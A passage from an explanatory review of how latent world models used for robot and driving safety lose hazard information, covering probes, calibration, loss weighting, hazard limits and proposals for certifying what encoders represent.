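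In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) instead plan for the worst plausible next latent. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the camera doesn't show how much oil is underneath, but the same motion leads to different outcomes in the training data. The world model therefore learns a spread of possible next latents, and the filter can guard against the worst of them. On a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

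Both methods work only if the hidden factor eventually changes the latent. In the two-variable system, the prediction error is zero and the next latent never varies, so neither method would add caution.

Another option is **conformal calibration**, which uses held-out unsafe actions to set the filter's threshold so that a new unsafe action of the same kind is accepted with at most a chosen probability. Mootz and colleagues set this limit to 2 percent for the maze whose block was nearly absent from the world model's latent. The calibrated filter accepted 1.8 percent of all hazardous actions, which was within the limit, but 15.3 percent of those that were hazardous because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most hazards in the maze came from walls, which the filter handled well. In all 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter made the same decision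 in both scenes, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

### A pan of wax and an opaque bottle

In the cases so far, the sensor captured the hazard and the encoder discarded it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study cases where the sensor hardly captures the hazard in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Researchers trained one filter on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and infrared images. Over 20 trials, the arm always lifted the pan in time when it used the filter trained with infrared. With the camera-only filter, it failed to lift the pan in 85 percent of trials.

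A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests why. The simulated vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but looks burnt to an ordinary camera only after it leaves. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle out before it overheated. With ordinary images, the filter learned to minimize visible damage by stopping the vehicle inside the zone, where it kept heating but no image ever showed a failure.

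To measure how much the encoded camera images revealed, the team trained a linear probe on them. The probe distinguished safe from overheated wax with an accuracy of 0.87, but accuracy is misleading when most frames are safe, because a probe that always predicts "safe" also scores well.

Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated the mutual information between the image and the safety label, divided by the label's entropy:

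$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

This measure is 0 if the image $X$ gives no information about the label $Y$, and 1 if it fully determines the label. The always-safe probe would score 0. The ordinary camera scored 0.22, compared with 0.80 for infrared. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe frames with the accuracy on unsafe ones, also revealed the problem, with 0.63 for the ordinary camera and 0.98 for infrared. These scores are lower bounds, because a better probe might extract more information, and the results for wax come from only about four held-out recordings.

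In the other experiment, models predicted whether a robot would fail by spilling rice as it tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full. Camera images scored 0.96 on the information measure because rice on a plate is easy to recognize, but they don't show whether an upright bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

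The touch sensor alone scored only 0.22 for detecting a spill in progress. An engineer who chose sensors by that score would have discarded the one that made spills predictable. The probe has to test for what determines future harm, which here is whether the bottle is full.

Kim and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. For the wax, they trained a model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the information score didn't improve (0.15), so the filter still couldn't determine how hot the wax was. It lifted the pan earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than the filter with an infrared camera. They conclude that the model had learned to respond to overheating by lifting the pan, but not exactly when to do so.

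For the rice, conformal calibration targeted a 12 percent rate of missed spills. The robot then spilled in 14 percent of full-bottle trials with either model. To achieve this, the camera-only filter had to step in whenever the predicted spill probability reached 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the filter with touch. Calibration made the camera-only robot safer by making it refuse most harmless pours. The filter let it pour from an empty bottle only 18 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent with touch.

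### Sensor or encoder?

A better distortion measure cannot restore what the sensor never recorded. If two states produce the same image, every encoder gives them the same latent. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive an upper bound on the reward that any policy can earn with a given sensor. For a single decision, the bound rises with the information the sensor gives about the state and with the reward that the best fixed action would earn. For example, a drone needs little sensor information if its obstacles always leave the same gap.

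To find out where a hazard was lost, an engineer can train a separate network on the original images to detect it, and compare the result with a probe on the latent:

| Probe on the latent | Network on the original images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The latent contains the hazard |
| Fails | Succeeds | The encoder dropped it |
| Fails | Fails | The sensor missed it, or both networks are too weak |

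The maze belongs in the middle row because a second encoder with the same input separated most of the paired scenes that the world model's latent had merged. The training objective caused that loss, and engineers can fix it without new hardware.

The bottle belongs in the last row because no image of an upright, opaque bottle shows its contents. The wax is less clear-cut. Kim and colleagues probed the encoded images rather than the originals, so in principle the encoder might have dropped a visible sign of temperature. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because they had already trained the encoder to help predict the safety labels, and the information score stayed low even when they also rewarded the encoder for predicting infrared images. A temperature signal in the original images would probably have shown up under that training. Much of the wax failure therefore comes from the choice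 of camera, and adding infrared confirmed this.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds the possibility that the system failed to combine observations over time. For example, it takes a sequence of images to show how long a pan has been on the hotplate. The comparison network should therefore receive as much history as the robot could use. Otherwise, an engineer may blame the camera for a fault in the system's memory.

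A linear probe, like Vakalis's linear formula, can miss information that is stored nonlinearly. This helps explain why linear probes worked better on a network's later layers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), even though later layers never add information about the input. And even when a probe finds information, that doesn't prove the planner or filter uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes about probes in general.

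### What engineers can find out before deployment

Most of these tests need only recordings or a simulator, so engineers can run them before the robot works near people. With a linear model of the robot, they can check before training any policy whether the encoder hides a growing mode that affects safety. With a simulator or motion-capture cameras, they can estimate the fiber defect by searching for pairs of states with almost the same latent but very different true safety. One such pair is enough to show that a filter on that latent needs a larger margin or another source of information.

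They should also look beyond average scores when they test predictions. In the rice experiment, the camera-only model and the model with touch scored almost the same overall at predicting safety (0.988 and 0.991, where 1 is perfect). But on the recordings where the two disagreed, the model with touch was right three times out of four. Comparing models with different sensors in this way can reveal a missing quantity that a single model's score does not show.

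A test that finds no merged pairs is weaker evidence than one that finds some. If an encoder separated all 600 randomly chosen pairs of scenes, it could still merge up to about 0.5 percent of such pairs, at 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to the hazard the engineers varied, in scenes like the ones they simulated.

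## Giving hazards explicit weight in the distortion measure

When a test shows that an encoder merges safe and unsafe scenes, engineers can retrain it under a measure that penalizes this more heavily. They can give more weight to errors in chosen parts of the image, set a separate limit on errors about the hazard, or train the encoder to predict hazard labels. Region weights and hazard labels have both worked in small tests, although predicting hazard labels had almost no effect in one design. The case for a separate limit is so far mainly mathematical.

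### Weighting a region of the image

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents that learned Pong, a video game of table tennis, with the help of world models. The researchers froze each world model and trained a new player from scratch inside it. In the real game, the new players did much worse than the original agents. One agent won by an average of 18.7 points, but the player trained inside its world model lost by 21, the largest possible margin. In the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished, changed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off a paddle. The researchers suspected that the ball gave too weak a training signal.

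Their remedy adds a term for the ball to the image loss:

$$L = L_{\text{img}} + \lambda\,E_{\text{ball}} + L_{\text{other}}, \qquad E_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $B$ is the set of pixels on the ball, found by a program that outlines objects in images, and $|B|$ is their number. $E_{\text{ball}}$ is the average error per ball pixel, so it doesn't shrink when the ball is small. It is zero when no ball is in view. $L_{\text{other}}$ contains the parts of the loss that don't concern the image.

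A reader can't tell from $\lambda$ alone how much the ball counts. Suppose the image has 4,096 pixels and the ball covers 8. If $L_{\text{img}}$ is an average over pixels, $\lambda = 0.1$ makes an error on a ball pixel count about 52 times as much as an error elsewhere. If $L_{\text{img}}$ is a sum over pixels, the same $\lambda$ makes an error on a ball pixel count about 1 percent more.

For a fair comparison, Lu and colleagues retrained each world model on the same 100,000 recorded steps, with and without the ball term, and then trained the same type of player inside every version. The scores are averages over three training runs:

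| World model | Chosen $\lambda$ | Score without ball term | Score with ball term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 0.01 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 1 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 0.01 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The term helped four of the five players, but all five still lost on average. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team tried three values of $\lambda$ for each model and picked the best-scoring one. STORM's main fault was a poor response to the player's actions, which reproducing the ball more accurately doesn't fix.

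Simulus gives the most direct evidence about encoders. It compresses images with one network and predicts with another. The team applied the ball term only to the compressing network, and the score rose by 11.7 points with no change to the predictor's loss.

A region average can still hide a small hazard if several hazards share one region. If a cable covers 60 pixels and a truck covers 2,000, the cable makes up only 3 percent of the pixels averaged. Designers can avoid this by giving each hazard its own term in the distortion measure.

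### Road users and accident videos

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) combines a region weight with new training data. Driving datasets contain almost no collisions, because the people who record them usually brake or swerve in time. A model trained on them therefore learns to predict that dangerous situations end well. The researchers gave two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, a dashcam image from about half a second before each of 100 real collisions, along with the path the car then took. Vista generated a video with a collision in 9 percent of cases and GEM in 12 percent. In the rest, the car often left its given path, or the other vehicle kept its distance or faded from view.

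The researchers trained their own model on routine driving mixed with accident videos, so that 41 percent of the training clips showed a crash. They also multiplied the error at each position by

$$W = 1 + q\,\bar{A}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is larger at positions inside a box around a road user, and $q$ is 1 if the boxes are available for that frame and 0 if they aren't. The new model generated a collision in 86 percent of the accident scenes. On 50 collision-free clips from the same dashcam collection, it generated a false collision in 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for each of the older models.

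The accident videos probably explain more of this gain than the weights do. The method scales $\bar{A}$ so that its squares add up to 1 over all 64,000 positions in a clip (25 frames of 40 by 64). Taken literally, this limits every weight to at most 2. If the boxes evenly cover 1 percent of the positions, each of those positions gets a weight of only about 1.04. A version trained without the box weights followed prescribed paths less accurately for vehicles and especially for pedestrians. But that comparison tested how well the model followed instructions about other road users' movements, not whether it could anticipate a collision.

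The weights also had no effect on the encoder, which the researchers took from an existing video model and kept frozen. If the encoder blurs a distant cyclist, the predictor can't restore the detail. The study is therefore better evidence for adding accidents to a predictor's training data than for reweighting an encoder.

The better predictions improved decisions. In 200 simulated scenes, two driving programs proposed different paths, only one of which was good. Choosing between them with the new model gave an average driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 with Vista and a best possible score of 0.959. The researchers then drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. In 30 frames where the dummy was crossing, the new model favoured braking every time and Vista 30 percent of the time. In 30 earlier frames, where driving on was correct, the new model wrongly favoured braking in three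 and Vista in none. The new model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short clip, which is far too slow for a moving car.

### Weights from a controller's sensitivity

Region weights require someone to name the important objects. Some designers instead measure which pixels affect an existing controller. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* does this by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the controller's action changes. Each pixel gets a sensitivity $\psi$ between 0 and 1, and its weight in the reconstruction loss is

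$$w = w_{\text{low}} + (w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}})\,\psi$$

A second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes any difference between the controller's action on the real image and its action on the reconstruction. The researchers trained only a decoder, which generates a camera image from a known physical state, but the same loss could train both an encoder and a decoder.

On MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 cut the average error in the controller's action from 0.249 to 0.020. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 brought little further improvement on any of four tasks. At 100, the image error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as high as without the term. According to the paper, this happens because the model then "fits the given controller rather than the camera". A new controller that relied on other parts of the image would get a poor picture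 of them.

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) updates the weights while the policy is still learning. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects the policy's action, averages the result over each object, and rescales it to a value $W'$ that averages 1 over the image. The final weight is $0.9\,W' + 0.1$. The added 0.1 makes reconstruction errors count at least a little everywhere in the image. Without it, a bad policy can produce a bad world model, which then keeps the policy bad.

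On a simulated running task with a distracting background, the full method raised the score from 158 to 383. Most of the gain didn't depend on the weights. The method also discourages the encoder from storing the agent's previous action, and that change alone raised the score to 324. With three runs per condition, the evidence for the weights is modest.

Sensitivity weights give too little weight to hazards that the policy doesn't respond to. Covering or changing such a hazard's pixels doesn't alter the action, so under this formula the hazard gets only a tenth of the average weight. The encoder is then penalized even less for discarding the information that the policy would need to learn to avoid the hazard.

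Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, avoid part of this problem by testing objects that aren't in the image. Their system starts with a low-resolution picture of the road and asks what the planner would do if there were an object at each of many places. If $S$ is the set of detected objects and $\pi$ the planner, the places that matter are

$$\{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

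where $o_x$ is a hypothetical object at $x$. The system then examines those places at high resolution, along with the detected objects that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as a full high-resolution check on about 98 percent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

Pham and colleagues use this map to allocate resolution, but a designer could also use it as a set of training weights. These would give weight to the space in front of a vehicle even if the recordings never showed anything there, although the encoder would still need examples of obstacles to learn to represent them. The planner must also react properly to the kind of object tested. If it has no rule for a loose cable, adding a hypothetical one will not change its plan.

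### A separate limit on errors about the hazard

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can state how accurately the latent must describe the hazard. In the example with variances of 16 for distance, 4 for slope and 0.25 for the cable, suppose the mean squared error on the cable must not exceed 0.04. Meeting this limit takes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.04} \approx 1.32 \text{ bits}$$

With a total of 3 bits, about 1.68 remain for the other two components, and each has an error of 2.5.

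This is equivalent to a weight. To minimize the total error $D_1 + D_2 + D_3$ while keeping the cable's error $D_3$ at or below 0.04, one adds a multiplier $\mu$ for the limit:

$$D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + \mu\,(D_3 - 0.04)$$

The 0.04 is a constant, so the encoder in effect minimizes $D_1 + D_2 + (1+\mu)\,D_3$, and the cable's implied weight is $1+\mu$. Reverse water-filling requires the weighted errors of all described components to be equal, so the weight is $2.5/0.04 = 62.5$ and $\mu$ is 61.5.

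The advantage of a limit is that the implied weight adjusts to the rate:

| Total bits | Implied weight on the cable | Error on distance | Error on slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 156 | 6.25 | 4 |
| 1 | The limit cannot be met | – | – |

At 9 bits, an equally weighted encoder already meets the limit, so $\mu$ is zero. At 1 bit, no encoder can meet it, and the designer finds this out before building the robot. The designer would get no such warning with a fixed weight of 62.5, which would produce an encoder with an error of about 0.13 on the cable, three times the limit.

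Theorists have solved several versions of this problem. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) sets separate limits on errors about a hidden state of interest and errors about the observation. When the observations are normally distributed and meet a further condition on how they relate to the state, the solution is reverse water-filling with weighted levels. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) gives each component its own limit and works out which limits restrict the encoder and which have a multiplier of zero.

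Meeting a limit may also take less than 1.32 bits if the cable is related to something the encoder describes anyway. *Semantic Compression with Side Information* (2022) gives a worked example in which the quantities are correlated and the encoder needs only enough rate to meet the stricter of two limits.

All of these results describe ideal codes. To train a neural encoder under a limit on hazard error, engineers can measure that error regularly, raise $\mu$ when it is above the limit and lower $\mu$ when it is below. This requires enough examples of the hazard. If an encoder has no failures on 20 test frames that contain the hazard, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

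### Worst cases and tails

A limit on the average error allows a few very large errors. *On privacy amplification, lossy compression, and their duality to channel coding* (2017) compares this limit with one on how often the error may exceed a target. The second limit is stronger because it also bounds the average. If the error exceeds 0.04 in at most 1 frame in 1,000 and never exceeds 100, the average is below 0.14.

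But an encoder can meet a limit of 1 frame in 1,000 by failing in every frame that contains a one-in-1,000 hazard. The designer needs to count failures only among the frames where the hazard appears, or to require a low failure rate in every situation separately. *Single-shot lossy compression* (2026) studies the latter requirement:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[d(X,\hat{X}) > d_{\max} \mid X\big] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for almost every value of } X$$

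The paper points out that if the encoder makes no random choices, this probability is either 0 or 1 for each observation. Any $\epsilon$ below 1 then requires the error never to exceed $d_{\max}$. This would apply to most robots, since engineers usually switch off the encoder's noise after training.

A strict limit takes more bits than an average limit. If the cable's squared error must stay below 0.04 every time, the encoder can round the cable's position to the nearest multiple of 0.4, which takes about 2.4 bits on average, compared with 1.32 for the average limit. For a rare yes-or-no hazard, even perfect reporting takes very few bits per frame if the code can combine many frames.

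Another option is to minimize the average error over the worst 1 percent of frames. If an encoder drops a one-in-1,000 hazard and makes no other errors, this tail average is 100 times the ordinary average. The method needs no hazard labels, so it can help with hazards that nobody has thought of. But the frames with the highest pixel error may contain moving leaves and sensor noise rather than hazards. A hazard that appears in one frame in a million also still has very little effect on the tail average.

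### Hazard labels as training targets

The remaining approach is to make the encoder predict whether an action is safe. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to do this in the maze where the world model's latent omitted a visible block. They trained a classifier on the unchanged latent of the planner's world model, added the safety labels to the world model's own training, or trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. In every case a safety filter checked each action, and the ball braked when the filter rejected one.

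To compare the latents, the team introduced a measure called **overlap**. They divided recorded moments into cells, each containing similar latents and similar actions, and labelled every action as safe or unsafe by its outcome. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. For example, if 30 out of 100 safe actions are in cells with at least one unsafe action, the overlap is 30 percent.

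Mootz and colleagues prove that this is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the data. They show that such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, including any safe actions in it, and that refusing only those cells is enough.

Measuring overlap requires only labelled recordings, not the true physical state that the fiber defect requires. But the result depends on cell size. With 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions, the overlap was 96 to 97 percent for the planner's latent, 94 to 96 percent when labels were added to its training, and 44 to 46 percent for the separate encoder. With 200 groups of latents, the figures were lower, at 84 to 86, 78 to 81 and 37 percent. A single wrong label can also make a whole cell count as unsafe. Overlap is therefore useful for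 comparing latents at the same cell size, but a single figure means little on its own.

The filters the team ran used trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell. The team set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions, then tested the filter on the 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. A filter separated a pair if it refused the action in the scene where the action was unsafe and accepted it in the other, where it was safe.

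| Latent used by the filter | Pairs separated | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the cause | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Planner's latent, trained with labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety latent (20 numbers) | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The separate encoder was clearly the best here. Its lower refusal rate for safe actions may come partly from presenting the information in a form the classifier could use easily. When the team gave the same classifier the true state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder's latent.

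The team then let the planner steer the ball in 150 trials, of which 109 had a goal that the ball could reach:

| Filter | Reachable goals reached | Trials ending in wall contact | Trials ending in block contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Planner's latent, trained with labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| True state | 74% | 3% | 0% |

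With the separate latent, the robot reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer collisions. It hit walls more often than with the other two learned filters, but those prevented most collisions by stopping it. They left it stranded in 61 and 68 percent of trials with a reachable goal, compared with 22 percent for the separate latent. The 2 percent guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, but the planner's actions may be riskier.

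Labels may still improve a world model's latent, since the team tried only one weight for the label term, 1, and trained the combined model only once. As with the cable, that weight may have been too low for the encoder to respond. The two accepted shares also suggest that the block caused no more than about an eighth of the unsafe actions, so the combined model could remove most of its label error by learning about the walls. A separate target for the block's position might have worked better, since Vakalis found that the number of independent targets matters, and the safety readout for cart-pole encoders succeeded with a target of that kind. All the results come from one maze and one type of world model.

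A separate encoder also leaves the planner without information about the block, so the planner keeps proposing actions that the filter has to stop. In every trial with a reachable goal, the start and the goal were on the same side of the block, so the planner never had to find a way around it.

### How explicit weights can fail

Every method that relies on a list of hazards leaves some out. The accident model's boxes cover people, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles, so a deer or a fallen tree keeps a weight of 1. A more aggressive version sets the weight of everything unlisted to zero. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, trained world models to reconstruct only the parts of an image that a person had marked as relevant. This worked well on most tasks with distracting backgrounds. But on a running task they marked the simulated animal but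 not the ground, and the agent did worse than one trained on complete images without distractions. They think the ground probably mattered for contact with the animal's feet. Inverse dynamics and directed distances don't need a list, but the first protects only what the robot's actions affect, and the second only what the robot can't undo.

Labels can also miss a hazard that is on the list. If the misses are random, they lower the hazard's average weight. In the 3-bit example, a cable needs a weight above 4 for the encoder to keep it. If the designer chooses 5 but the labels miss 30 percent of cables, the average weight is 3.8 and the encoder drops the cable. Systematic misses are worse. If the labelling program never finds cables against a bright sky, those cables keep a weight of 1 whatever the designer chooses.

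When a method reconstructs only the marked parts, a missed label does more damage, because it trains the decoder to draw nothing where the object is. Kim, Lanier and colleagues found that their labelling program sometimes left out parts of the simulated body, and the world model learned to leave them out too. They trained a second output to predict the labels, and ignored the image error wherever this output marked a pixel as relevant but the labelling program didn't. This raised the score on the running task from 486 to 619. The fix works when the misses are brief and irregular, because the second output can learn from the other frames, but it doesn't work when the labels always miss the same thing.

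People can make similar mistakes when defining a label. In the maze study, the original labels counted collisions that happened while the ball was braking but not those that happened while the robot was still pushing it. Mootz and colleagues corrected the labels for the tests but had already trained all the encoders and classifiers on the original ones.

Good weights don't transfer reliably from one system to another. In Pong, the best $\lambda$ for one world model was 100 times the best value for another, even though the ball and the recordings were the same. An engineer who copies a weight from a published system has little reason to expect the same protection. It is safer to measure the error on the hazard after training, or to set a limit on that error and learn the weight during training.

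An encoder can also learn to satisfy a hazard detector without representing the hazard well. If everyone in a warehouse's training images wears an orange vest, the encoder can predict "person" by keeping only patches of orange, and it then loses a visitor in a grey coat. The accident study tested for this kind of shortcut. Its model might have learned that dashcam footage of a certain style usually ends in a crash, so the researchers tested it on uneventful clips in the same style. The rate of false collisions was 8 percent, compared with 86 percent for real accidents, which suggests that the model relied mostly on the traffic situation. Engineers can test encoders for shortcuts by changing the hazard's colour, size and background, and by using a detector that had no part in training.

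Finally, protecting one hazard can make other information less accurate, as it did for the rest of the drone's image and for the slope of the ground in the cable example. That loss may be acceptable if it affects only wallpaper, but an average score won't show where the loss occurred. Engineers should therefore test the same set of hazards before and after changing a weight, including those whose weight didn't change. A separate safety encoder avoids this trade-off because it leaves the planner's latent unchanged, but it requires extra computation.

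### Setting and disclosing the weights

In the studies above, the researchers who built each system also decided what to protect and by how much. The company that trains a commercial robot's encoder often won't know where customers will use the robot. A warehouse operator may know that cables hang over one aisle but can't change the training loss. The people who walk through that aisle bear the risk and usually have no say in what the encoder protects or by how much.

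The operator, or a regulator acting for the public, could sensibly set limits in physical terms and let the supplier choose whatever weights meet them. For example, the robot might be required to detect a cable 5 millimetres thick at 4 metres in at least 999 of 1,000 appearances. To support that figure at 95 percent confidence, the supplier would need about 3,000 test appearances without a miss. Such requirements are expensive to test, but people can debate them without understanding the loss function.

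In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem* proposed making suppliers document what their models' latents contain. It argues that lawsuits over AI have focused on training data and outputs and neglected the stage in between, when a model learns its internal representations without human labels. A model that trains robots might, for example, misjudge how easily glass breaks or how far a vehicle travels before it stops, and the proposal would treat such errors as design defects. Before licensing a model, the supplier would audit its latent space and produce a "Representation-to-Risk certification", which the proposal compares to the safety data sheet for a hazardous material.

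The proposal also includes a legal incentive. A supplier that followed a published set of data-management controls would be presumed not to have been negligent about defects from this stage of training. An injured person could overturn the presumption by showing that the supplier knew of a risk and failed to apply the control designed for it. Companies that later adapt or deploy the model would be liable for defects they introduced themselves.

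The certificate would help a robot's buyer only if it covered physical hazards. As proposed, it lists the kinds of bias the supplier looked for, the tests for memorized personal data, and any remedies. The proposal treats audits of physical representations separately and does not specify what they must contain. For an encoder, a useful certificate would list the hazards tested, the error on each at the rate the customer will use, the number of examples, and how the supplier obtained the labels. Publishing only the hazard weights would not be enough, because the same weight can protect a cable at 3 bits and have no effect at 1 bit.

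*The Foundry Problem* bases the supplier's liability on the claim that later companies can't repair these defects. That claim is too strong for a robot whose operator still has the camera images. The maze experiment shows that adding a separate encoder can recover a hazard that the original latent dropped. The claim is more accurate when a customer buys only latents, or when the supplier doesn't allow changes to the robot.

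Suppliers could also game certification. If they choose which hazards to report, they can pick the ones their encoder already handles well. If a regulator publishes a fixed list, suppliers can tune their encoders to it, much as codec developers can tune to a video quality score. An independent auditor could reduce both problems by keeping some hazards secret until the test and replacing them after each round.
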